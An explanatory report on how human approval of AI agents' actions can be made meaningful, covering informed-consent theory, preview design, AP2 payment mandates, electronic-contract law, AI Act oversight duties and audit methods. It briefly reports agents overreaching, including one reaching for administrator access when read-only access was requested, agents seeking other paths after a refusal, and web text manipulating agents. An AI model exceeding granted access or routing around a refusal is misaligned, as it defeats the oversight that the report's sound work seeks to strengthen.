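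A person can make an autonomous decision without giving legally valid consent, and vice versa. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's examples, 19-year-old Carol decides to give a kidney to her twin sister after long discussions with the transplant team. Her decision is autonomous, but it has no legal effect because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at 21. A North Carolina statute of the time, on the other hand, made a signed form valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient hadn't. Jay Katz, a critic they discuss, thought the courts had made informed consent a "cruel hoax" by reducing it to a duty to warn.

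An "approve" button usually works like the North Carolina form. Suppose the firm's rule is that the agent may delete files once a manager presses the button. A manager who misunderstood the preview can still authorize the deletion by pressing it, while a partner's agreement over the phone doesn't count, even if the partner understands the deletion perfectly.

Faden and Beauchamp accept that institutions need rules, but think people should judge the rules by how well they track autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer approvals that aren't autonomous.

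Testing whether people understand a preview before they approve it can prevent uninformed approvals, but it can also block some informed ones. Suppose 100 managers want to approve a permanent deletion and 60 of them understand it. With only an approve button, the software accepts all 100 approvals, 40 of them uninformed. If managers must first answer how many files could never be restored, perhaps 55 of the 60 answer correctly and 10 of the other 40 guess right. The software then accepts only 10 uninformed approvals but rejects five informed ones. The question is probably worth asking before a permanent deletion, because those five managers can look again. It would be a nuisance before renaming a folder.

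The full medical standard would be excessive for most of what agents do. Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, though they grant it could extend to appliance repairs or bank withdrawals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats informed consent as a requirement for substantial interventions in someone's body or private sphere, not trivial ones. Deleting a person's only copy of a document is much closer to a substantial intervention than sorting a list is.

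### What each condition requires of a preview

A textbook definition that Faden and Beauchamp quote requires a doctor to disclose the nature of the treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives with their own risks and benefits. A list of steps covers only the first of these. For the shared folder, a fuller disclosure might look like this:

| A doctor discloses | The preview would show |
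|---|---|
| What the treatment is | The agent will permanently delete 1,840 files |
| Its risks | 1,628 of them have no other copy, and nobody has checked how long the law requires the firm to keep them |
| Its benefits | Staff will find current files more easily |
| The alternatives | The agent could move the files to a holding folder for 30 days, which saves no space at first but lets staff recover them |

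The alternative is probably the most useful addition, because a manager who sees only one plan may not realise that a safer one exists. The preview should also show how much freedom the approval gives the agent, including whether it may change its method without asking again. Faden and Beauchamp point out that people can authorise either a range of actions within general guidelines or one exact procedure.

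Disclosure matters only as a way to produce understanding. Faden and Beauchamp note that a physician undergoing a procedure could give well-informed consent without being told anything. Likewise, a programmer who wrote the firm's clean-up script might not need the preview. Proof that the company's screen displayed every fact therefore shows only that the manager had a chance to understand them.

Informed consent requires substantial rather than complete understanding. The manager doesn't have to know what `-mtime` means, but does need to know the facts that would change the decision. The consent-form trials showed that feeling informed is poor evidence of this understanding. Being able to explain what would happen if a client asked for one of the deleted files would be better evidence than repeating "1,840 files", which would show only that the manager had read the number.

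People must also understand what pressing the button does. In Faden and Beauchamp's account, someone who authorises an act must know that they are taking responsibility for it and giving another person permission to proceed. A button labelled "Permanently delete 1,840 files" is hard to misread, but if it is labelled "Continue", the manager may expect another screen before anything happens.

It is harder to judge whether an approval is voluntary when a manager can only accept or refuse the preview, and refusing means clearing the folder by hand. But a lack of good options doesn't by itself make an approval involuntary. Faden and Beauchamp's condition concerns control by other people, and a patient with only one effective treatment can still consent to it. A manager who refuses at the start is also no worse off than before they asked the agent for help.

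People are less free to refuse a plan when somebody else has made refusing harder. An employer may set deadlines that staff can meet only by approving whatever the agent proposes. An agent that asks for approval halfway through a job may leave the folder in a mess if the manager refuses. Designers can also steer people by highlighting "approve", or by demanding a reason for refusing but not for approving. Yan avoided some of this pressure by describing each action without recommending approval. A designer can make refusal easier by letting people reject a single step, choose a safer alternative, or stop and restore the folder. If a timer approves the plan because nobody answered, there is no act of consent.

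Faden and Beauchamp define competence as the ability to perform a particular task, so a person can be competent to make one decision and not another. The manager can judge which clients' files the firm needs but not whether a shell command is safe. A single approval from the manager would cover a technical judgement they can't make. The firm could instead have the manager approve the list of files and a programmer approve the command.

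People also can't authorise what isn't theirs to decide. If the signed lease belongs to the client, Ostrow, the manager's approval can't replace Ostrow's permission, even if the manager fully understood the preview.

### Two approvals with the same log

Suppose someone at the firm opened the Ostrow lease last month, so it appears on the preview's list of 37 recently opened files. The manager spots it, and the software records this:

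```
16:42:07  Preview shown to the manager
16:42:49  Manager opened the list of 37 recently opened files
16:43:20  Manager removed Ostrow/2021/lease-signed.pdf
16:43:58  Manager approved: permanently delete 1,839 files
```

In one version of the story, the manager knows that 1,627 of the remaining files have no other copy. Last week they checked that the firm keeps in a separate system the signed originals and every record the law requires. They have decided the firm can do without the rest.

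In the other version, the manager remembers an earlier plan in which the agent would copy "anything important" to the archive. They think this includes nearly everything and take "permanently" to mean that the files will never return to the shared folder. If a client asks for an old letter, the manager expects to find it in the archive.

In both versions, the preview disclosed the same facts and the manager was equally free to refuse. Only the manager in the first version gave informed consent, but both approvals satisfy the firm's rule. The log even makes the uninformed manager look careful, because it shows they found and saved the lease.

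The outcome might not show the difference either. The mistaken manager will never discover the mistake if no client asks for a deleted letter, and an informed manager may regret a decision they fully understood.

More detailed logging would help with more obvious cases, such as someone who approves after one second. To tell these two managers apart, the software would have to ask a question such as "If a client wants a deleted file next month, can we restore it?" The informed manager would answer that the firm could restore only the 212 files with copies in the archive and anything in the separate system. The other would probably say yes. Storing the answer would give the firm some evidence of understanding, though people who saw the same question every day would soon learn what to type.

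The log should at least include an exact copy of the preview. Without one, nobody can establish later what the manager had a chance to understand.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

A company could alter its own log, so payment companies want stronger evidence that a customer approved a purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, supplies it with signed digital documents called mandates. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for signing in securely. When the customer is present, a purchase works roughly like this:

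1. The shopping agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate for the merchant, covering the purchase, and a Payment Mandate for the payment companies, covering the payee, amount and card.
3. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows the contents to the customer and confirms who they are, perhaps with a fingerprint.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, so nobody can reuse the payment approval for another basket.
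5. The merchant and the payment companies verify the mandates and return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the trusted surface to run on predictable code instead of a language model. This is a good rule because it means the agent that requests approval can't also control the approval screen.

The signatures can settle some disputes. Anyone with the mandates can check which key signed them, for which basket and for what amount, so a customer can't later claim to have approved a smaller payment, and a merchant can't raise the price unnoticed.

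How much a signature proves about the customer depends on whose key made it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two arrangements. In the first, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside organisation issued to the customer. In the second, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after its software obtains the customer's consent. If the customer denies having approved anything, the second kind of signature is only the company's assurance that they did.

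The words on the screen may also differ from what the customer signs. In one example from the documentation, in which a customer is buying a Holland Lop rabbit for $150, the agent's request contains the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandates to be signed. The mandates contain the merchant's checkout in an encoded form that no customer could read. An auditor should therefore check that the trusted surface builds its text from the signed checkout, or at least compares the two.

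Even a mandate that exactly matches the screen can't show that the customer understood the purchase. AP2's supporters make quite different claims about mandates. An earlier version of AP2's home page called the customer's signature "non-repudiable proof of their intent". UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, from a related shopping standard, describes stored mandates as "evidence of user consent". Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says they capture what a user has authorised an agent to do. His description is the most accurate of the three, provided that "authorised" means only that the customer completed the required procedure.

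If the teacher's agent had bought the aquarium tickets through AP2, the checkout might have listed "Youth, resident: 50". The aquarium's signature would confirm the price, and the teacher's would confirm the purchase. Neither signature would show whether the teacher knew that the children had to live in the state.

A customer can also sign a mandate in advance that sets limits instead of listing a finished basket, and leave the agent to buy later. In one of AP2's examples, the customer tells the agent to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price easily, but it can't check "close to the main stage" until the phrase is translated into a list of acceptable seats. If the customer signs only the price limit, the agent could buy two seats at the back for $1,000 and still comply with the mandate.

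AP2 has some protections against this. The agent must repeat back what it thinks the customer wants, and an unsure merchant can require the customer to return and confirm. AP2 also recommends that mandates expire as soon as the task allows. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can fully prevent hostile text on a website from manipulating an agent, so AP2 uses signed limits to cap the damage. Customers can benefit from a spending cap even if they didn't read the rest of the mandate.

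AP2 has no rule for who should pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. Its documentation lists the customer, the agent's developer, the merchant and the payment companies as candidates. The protocol is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use to set their own rules.

### Laws that require a chance to correct mistakes

Some older laws on electronic contracts address the moment before an order becomes final. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Section 10 of the act appears in Arizona's statutes as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

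The section protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's automated system. For example, a customer on a shop's website might type 100 storage boxes instead of 10. If the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, the customer can undo the order, provided they tell the shop promptly after discovering the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the boxes, and have not benefited from them.

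A confirmation screen therefore has a legal effect even if the customer doesn't read it. Once the website has shown "100 boxes" with a way to change the number, the customer can't rely on this part of section 10, though the general law of mistake may still help.

Section 10 helps less when the customer's own agent makes the mistake. If the customer asked their agent for 10 boxes and it ordered 100, the customer made no error, and the agent wasn't another person's. If the agent also clicked through the shop's confirmation screen by itself, a preview from that agent would have been the only chance for a human to notice the mistake, and section 10 doesn't require that preview.

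Article 11 of the EU's e-Commerce Directive (*Directive 2000/31/EC*, 2000) requires online sellers to give customers effective and accessible technical means of finding and correcting input errors before they order. Businesses dealing with each other can agree to waive this requirement, and it doesn't cover contracts made entirely by email. EU Monitor notes that the seller must also explain clearly how to make corrections. Unlike section 10, article 11 doesn't itself give the customer a right to undo the order.

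Both laws require an opportunity to correct an error, whether or not the customer uses it. This is reasonable for typing errors, because customers know what they meant to type and can recognise a wrong number. It works less well for an agent's hidden assumptions, such as the residents' ticket price, because the customer may not recognise them as errors.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating whether a reviewer can exercise real judgement. *Article 14*, in the current text on the European Commission's page, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

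These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education and asylum, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that is a regulated product or part of one. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

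Article 14 probably won't cover the accounting firm's agent, since clearing out a folder isn't a high-risk use. It could cover an agent that grades students' exams and asks a teacher to approve the marks.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty as requiring only a notice. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" under the exam marks would then satisfy the duty, though it would do little to help a teacher with 200 exams to approve by Friday. They argue for reading the duty as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias.

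They also point out that Article 14 places the awareness duty on the provider, which controls the system's design. But automation bias also depends on workload, training and tiredness, which the organisation using the system largely controls. That organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, but the awareness duty doesn't apply to it.

Enforcement will be difficult because a single decision can't prove automation bias. A teacher who accepts a wrong mark may have thought about it carefully and disagreed with the examiner who later called it wrong. A series of decisions is more informative. If the teacher approved 200 sets of marks in four minutes, the log is good evidence that they didn't review the marks, even though it shows 200 valid approvals.

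Under the Act, organisations that use AI to identify people remotely, for example by their faces, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

### Respecting a choice or shifting the blame

There is a good case that a clear preview respects people's right to decide even if they skim it. The manager may reasonably prefer to spend the time on clients. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all treatment decisions. The manager could likewise leave the details to an agent, and software that required careful reading would override that choice.

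But the patient in this comparison knows they are handing over serious decisions. The manager who thought the archive held nearly everything hadn't chosen to risk losing 1,627 files, because they didn't know about the risk. Skimming can count as a decision to leave the details to the agent only if the person understands what is at stake. This is another reason to put permanent losses in the summary.

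Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, offer a different defence, rejecting the view that consent is valid only if it is an autonomous authorisation. They argue that validity depends largely on whether the party asking for consent treats the other person fairly. This standard is more practical because a company can control how it presents a deletion but can't see what the manager is thinking. If it explains the deletion clearly, allows enough time and makes refusal easy, it has arguably met its obligations.

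But what is fair depends on what the company knows about its users. If a company's own testers usually approve a dangerous command, as Anthropic's did, it can't reasonably treat a user's approval as a considered judgement that the command was safe. The company could still treat the manager's choice between moving and deleting files as a real decision, because that choice needs no technical knowledge.

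The opposing argument is that approvals shift blame onto people who could not have judged what they approved. Someone who authorises an act normally takes on some of the responsibility for it. If they had no realistic way to evaluate the proposal, the record makes them look responsible for a decision they never really made. The company that wrote the preview and the employer who set the workload can then cite the record to deflect blame.

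This objection is persuasive for shell commands and hidden rules but weaker for the Ostrow lease. The manager knew about the dispute and the agent didn't, so the manager was best placed to stop that deletion. People who bore no responsibility for their approvals would also have less reason to read the previews. Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability for outcomes among the factors that influence automation bias.

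Even fully informed approval doesn't excuse careless work by the agent's designer. Faden and Beauchamp assume that the person authorized to act will do so responsibly and without negligence. The manager who approved deleting 1,839 listed files accepted the loss of those files, but not the risk that badly written software would delete others.

It therefore seems fairer to assign responsibility for each mistake according to who could have prevented it. The table applies this moral standard to some possible failures, though a court might divide liability differently:

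| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The manager overlooked the lease in a list of 37 files | The manager, if they had time to read the list |
| The preview left out the agent's three-year rule | The company that designed the preview |
| The manager had 200 other approvals to deal with that day | The partners who set the workload |
| The agent deleted records that the law required the firm to keep | The firm, by giving the software its retention periods |
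| A payment screen showed a different amount from the signed mandate | The company that runs the trusted surface |

If the log contained only the manager's name and the time, an investigator couldn't tell these cases apart. The investigator could distinguish most of them if the log also included the exact preview, the number of approvals the manager handled that day and the name of whoever set the agent's rules.

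## Testing whether a preview works

An auditor can't tell from an approval log whether the manager understood a preview, but can test whether a preview design helps people like the manager. The auditor shows these people many previews, a few with known flaws, and records which ones they reject and what they expect to happen. Researchers have used most parts of the procedure below, though apparently never all together.

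### Choosing tasks and planting flaws

The tasks should resemble the agent's real work, and the participants should be people who would normally approve it. At the accounting firm, the auditor could collect 80 requests that staff have recently made, run the agent on a copy of the files, and check that the previews are sound. The auditor then plants a flaw in four of them:

| Kind of flaw | What the person asked for | What the flawed preview shows |
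|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Send Harlow its tax return | The message goes to Ostrow |
| Missing step | Archive last year's files, then delete the originals | The agent deletes the originals without archiving them |
| Overreach | Give the bookkeeper read-only access to billing | The bookkeeper gets full administrative control |
| Hidden assumption | Remove contracts that are no longer in force | The agent treats any contract unchanged for three years as expired |

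The overreach comes from a real incident at Anthropic, where Claude reached for an administrator's role after someone asked for read-only billing access. *AutoBuddy* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated workplace, is another source of realistic flaws. Its agents replied on the wrong channel, left people out of an audience, and took on requests that were old or meant for somebody else.

Each kind of error should appear in several tasks, with different participants seeing different combinations of error and task. Ghosh and colleagues used a different kind of error in each flawed task, so they couldn't tell whether people missed an error because of its kind or because of the task.

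Before the test, someone who knows about the flaws should look for each one in every preview design. If a design doesn't show a flaw, the reader can't be blamed for missing it, but the miss should still count against the design's score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats noticing the relevant cues as a precondition for oversight and notes that a poor interface or too little time can keep people from noticing them.

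The preview's designers shouldn't see the planted flaws, because they could adjust the preview to reveal only those. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, took this precaution by testing Anthropic's automated check on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. After Anthropic improved the check, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

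Approving a flawed preview must not cause harm. The auditor can work on copies or change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did.

### Groups and sessions

The auditor randomly assigns each participant to one of four groups. The first sees only the request and a button to approve it, the second sees a written plan, and the third sees a summary with counts, rules and recipients. The fourth sees the same summary plus warnings from an automated check. The auditor also runs the check alone on all 80 previews and counts its false alarms.

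Random assignment should continue until recruitment ends. Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, and so had to repeat the analysis on the 94 people originally assigned at random. Among them, standing rules still blocked less overreach than approving every action, by 25 percentage points, compared with 20 points in the full sample.

Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and Hossain and colleagues' about 20, probably too short for much habituation. The firm's staff could review eight previews a day for ten working days, between other tasks. Each person would get one flawed preview in every block of 20, at a random position. If the order of the flaws also varies from person to person, the auditor can compare early and late detection in the same people, which wasn't possible in Anthropic's trial.

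Four flaws in 80 previews is a rate of 5%. Half of the actions in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, and the researchers warn that reviewers may behave differently when violations are rare. If the firm's agent makes serious mistakes in fewer than one in 20 jobs, even this test will probably overstate the share of mistakes that people catch.

### Detection, false alarms, time and confidence

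A rejection should count as a detection only if the reviewer identifies the flaw. Otherwise, someone who rejects the billing preview because they dislike its wording would get credit for spotting the overreach. Similarly, a request for a different approach to a sound job is not a false alarm unless the reviewer says the preview is wrong.

Detection and false alarms have to be read together, because a preview may simply make people more cautious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say "reject". The ability, called sensitivity, is:

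```
sensitivity = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)
```

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects flawed and sound previews equally often has a sensitivity of 0.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw a short description rejected 45.0% of unsafe actions and 8.3% of safe ones, a sensitivity of about 1.3. With the consequence statement, they rejected 75.8% of unsafe actions and 14.2% of safe ones, a sensitivity of about 1.8. They were better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, but also more inclined to reject actions in general.

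The auditor should decide beforehand how many extra false alarms are acceptable. People approved only two fewer of the 120 safe actions with the consequence statement than with the full log, but the sample was too small to rule out a drop in approvals of more than five percentage points.

A test should measure how long people spend reading the preview, not the time between the request and their answer. Yu and colleagues found that the median wait for a review of an agent's code rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience, but the code was probably waiting in a queue for most of that time.

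Participants should also state how sure they are of each decision, from 0 to 100%. Their confidence matters most when they miss a flaw, because a confident reviewer won't ask a colleague, as one with doubts might. Averaging over all participants hides this. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) showed 30 people simulated requests from a cryptocurrency wallet. Forty per cent would have signed a phishing request. Average confidence in that decision was 3.8 out of 5, close to the 4.0 for a routine vote, but the 3.8 includes the people who correctly refused, so it doesn't show how sure the others were.

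The Brier score puts confidence and correctness into one number. It is the average of:

```
(stated confidence − result)²     result = 1 if the decision was right, 0 if wrong
```

Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure and wrong scores 0.81, someone who is 60% sure and wrong scores 0.36, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Hossain and colleagues report scores of 0.210 for the short description and 0.143 for the consequence statement.

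### Asking people what will have changed

None of these measures shows directly whether people know what the agent will do. For that, the auditor needs a prediction test, in which participants say what will have changed once the agent has finished. After someone approves the clean-up of the shared folder, the questions might be:

1. A client asks next month for a letter from 2019. Will the firm still have a copy?
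2. Someone opens an old contract tonight without changing it. Will the agent still delete it?
3. Will anyone outside the firm hear about the deletions?

The second question is the most revealing. Under the firm's three-year rule, the agent would still delete the contract, because opening a file doesn't change it. A manager who thinks "old" means "unused" would expect the agent to keep the contract because it had been opened.

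Approval can't serve the same purpose, because people with different beliefs can make the same decision. The two managers whose approvals looked the same in the log would have answered the first question differently, and the auditor could check their answers by running the agent on a copy. A person can also understand a preview perfectly and still reject it.

Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions have used such tests for years. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) credits Doshi-Velez and Kim with proposing them in 2017 and adds two features that suit previews. The first is a comparison group that gets no explanation. If people who see only the request answer 40% of the questions correctly and people who see the plan answer 45%, the plan helped very little. The second is a question about what the system would do if the case were slightly different, like the question about the opened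 contract.

*TxSum* (2025) offers a simple template for the questions. Its participants chose a cryptocurrency transaction's main purpose, an action it involved and its main risk, and received a score from 0 to 3. They separately rated the statement "I understand what this transaction does."

It is wise to keep people's ratings of their own understanding separate from their measured accuracy. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted charts. Each group saw highlighting that was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. If the same is true of previews, self-ratings are least useful when the preview is misleading.

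Accurate prediction is also limited evidence of understanding. Some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the AI had used. An auditor should therefore occasionally ask people for a reason, and avoid questions they can answer by repeating a number from the screen.

People who expect questions will read more carefully than usual, so it is better to ask about only a few of the 80 previews, without warning, after the participant has decided and the preview has disappeared. The questions should follow both sound and flawed previews, because asking only about flawed ones would show participants which previews were flawed.

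The auditor should score each answer twice, once against what the preview implied and once against what the agent did. Suppose the preview shows that the agent will keep a copy of every file it deletes, and the manager predicts this, but the agent makes no copies. The manager understood the preview, but the agent's actions didn't match it.

### How many people the test needs

Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The usual approximate 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n people is:

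```
p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)
```

This gives an interval of 11.5% to 15.6% for the testers. If 7 of 50 people had refused the command, the rate would be about the same, but the interval would run from about 4% to 24%. The interval accounts only for chance differences in who took part, not for whether a test environment resembles real work.

Comparing two designs takes more people than many studies recruit. If people catch 14% of flaws with one design and 30% with another, and each person sees one flaw, a study needs about 104 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 14% and 20% would take about 614 per group.

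Showing each person several flaws reduces the number, but not in proportion, because a careless reviewer is likely to miss all of them. If each person sees m flaws and the correlation between their results is r, then:

```
people per group = people needed with one flaw each × (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m
```

If each person is tested on four flaws and the correlation between their results is 0.3, each group needs about 50 people instead of 104. The correlation is a guess, but a small pilot could estimate it. If the auditor treated the four results as independent, the calculation would give only 26 people per group, and the test would probably be inconclusive. The firm would need about 200 people for all four groups, so a company that sells the agent is better placed to run the test than a small customer.

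Detection rates are easier to interpret as counts. Take an invented company whose agent produces 1,000 previews, of which 20 are flawed. Its reviewers catch 14% of the flaws and raise false alarms on 8% of the sound previews:

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Sound | 78 | 902 | 980 |
| Total | 81 | 919 | 1,000 |

Only about one rejection in 27 stops a real flaw. The reviewers catch three flaws, and rejecting 8% of the previews at random would have caught one or two. At half a minute per preview, they spend more than eight hours on the reviews. That may be worthwhile if each flaw would destroy a client's only records, but not if someone could undo it in a minute.

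### Measures that mislead

Companies often have other figures, but most are weak evidence of whether a preview works. Preference is unreliable because people may not find the most errors in the layout they like best. Satisfaction is also unreliable, since Yan's participants felt in control even under the design that blocked the least overreach.

An auditor also can't assume that people who worry about risk review actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions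 carelessly.

Approval and rejection rates don't separate good reviewers from bad ones, as the figures for Claude Code's plans showed. The invented company's approval rate of 91.9% would be the same if its reviewers had rejected 17 flawed previews and 64 sound ones. A change in either rate could come from the agent, the tasks or the reviewers.

Software can record clicks on "show details" automatically, but a click shows only that someone opened a list. The number of clicks may also fall when a preview gets better. If the designer moves an email's recipients into the summary, fewer people will need to open the message to check them. Clicks are still useful for finding out why people missed a flaw. If nobody opened the list that contained the flaw, the designer should probably move that information to the summary.

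### Whether review changed the outcome

*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal, so even a correct rejection may not prevent harm. A reviewer's correction can also introduce a new mistake. Two recent methods measure what happens after the review, though both studies used AI models as reviewers.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomised which of an agent's tool calls were reviewed. In one experiment, a customer-service agent handled orders for a simulated shop. Each time it proposed a tool call, the software chose at random whether to run the call directly or send it to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The agent then continued, and the researchers compared how often it completed the task after reviewed and unreviewed calls.

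Because reviews were assigned at random, the comparison isn't distorted by people choosing to review the hardest jobs. It can also show where review is most useful. For an agent running on GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes improved the results, while the evidence for payment changes was inconclusive. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing time and calculation calls as a group had an uncertain benefit of 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. Reviewing calls to one tool in that group, which builds timestamps from dates, had an estimated benefit of 6.9 points.

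Sawarni and colleagues tested many groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these benefits may be due to chance. They recommend confirming promising ones in a separate trial.

The accounting firm could use the same method with human reviewers for work it can undo, such as moving files to a holding folder. Software would send a random half of these jobs to the manager for review, and after a few months the firm would compare the mistakes in the two halves. The firm shouldn't skip review at random for permanent deletions or payments.

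Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replayed the same job with and without a correction. They used a simulated retailer's back office, where software could restore everything to the moment before any step. A model proposed one replacement action, and the original agent continued from there five times. The agent also continued five times from its own original action, which served as a placebo:

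```
effect of the correction = success rate with the correction
                         − success rate with the original action
```

In one case, an agent had left something out of an email to a customer. Several models corrected the email, and all five continuations from each corrected version succeeded, compared with one in five from the original. Another model instead changed the refund that came before the email, which did harm. None of the five continuations from its change succeeded, compared with three of five from the original refund.

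The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed jobs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, a useless reviewer could have appeared to cause these successes.

They also had five models supervise jobs in progress. Each could replace one action, just before the agent did something irreversible, and wasn't told whether the job would fail. The score subtracted five points for every interruption. The best supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, stepped in on 59 of 62 failing jobs and 2 of 25 successful ones. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the failing jobs by 45.2 percentage points when it could study the whole record afterwards, but by only 30.6 when it had to act during the job. This is a reason to test human reviewers at the moment of approval rather than on finished records, although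 these figures don't predict how people would do.

An auditor could replay human corrections in the same way. If a participant edits the plan for the shared folder, the auditor restores the copy and runs the agent five times with the original plan and five times with the edited one. Suppose the agent keeps every file the firm needs in four of the runs with the edited plan but only one with the original. The edit then raised the success rate by 60 percentage points, though five runs of each are too few to be sure how large the effect is. The method works only where software can restore the starting point, so it can't show how a client would have reacted to a different email.
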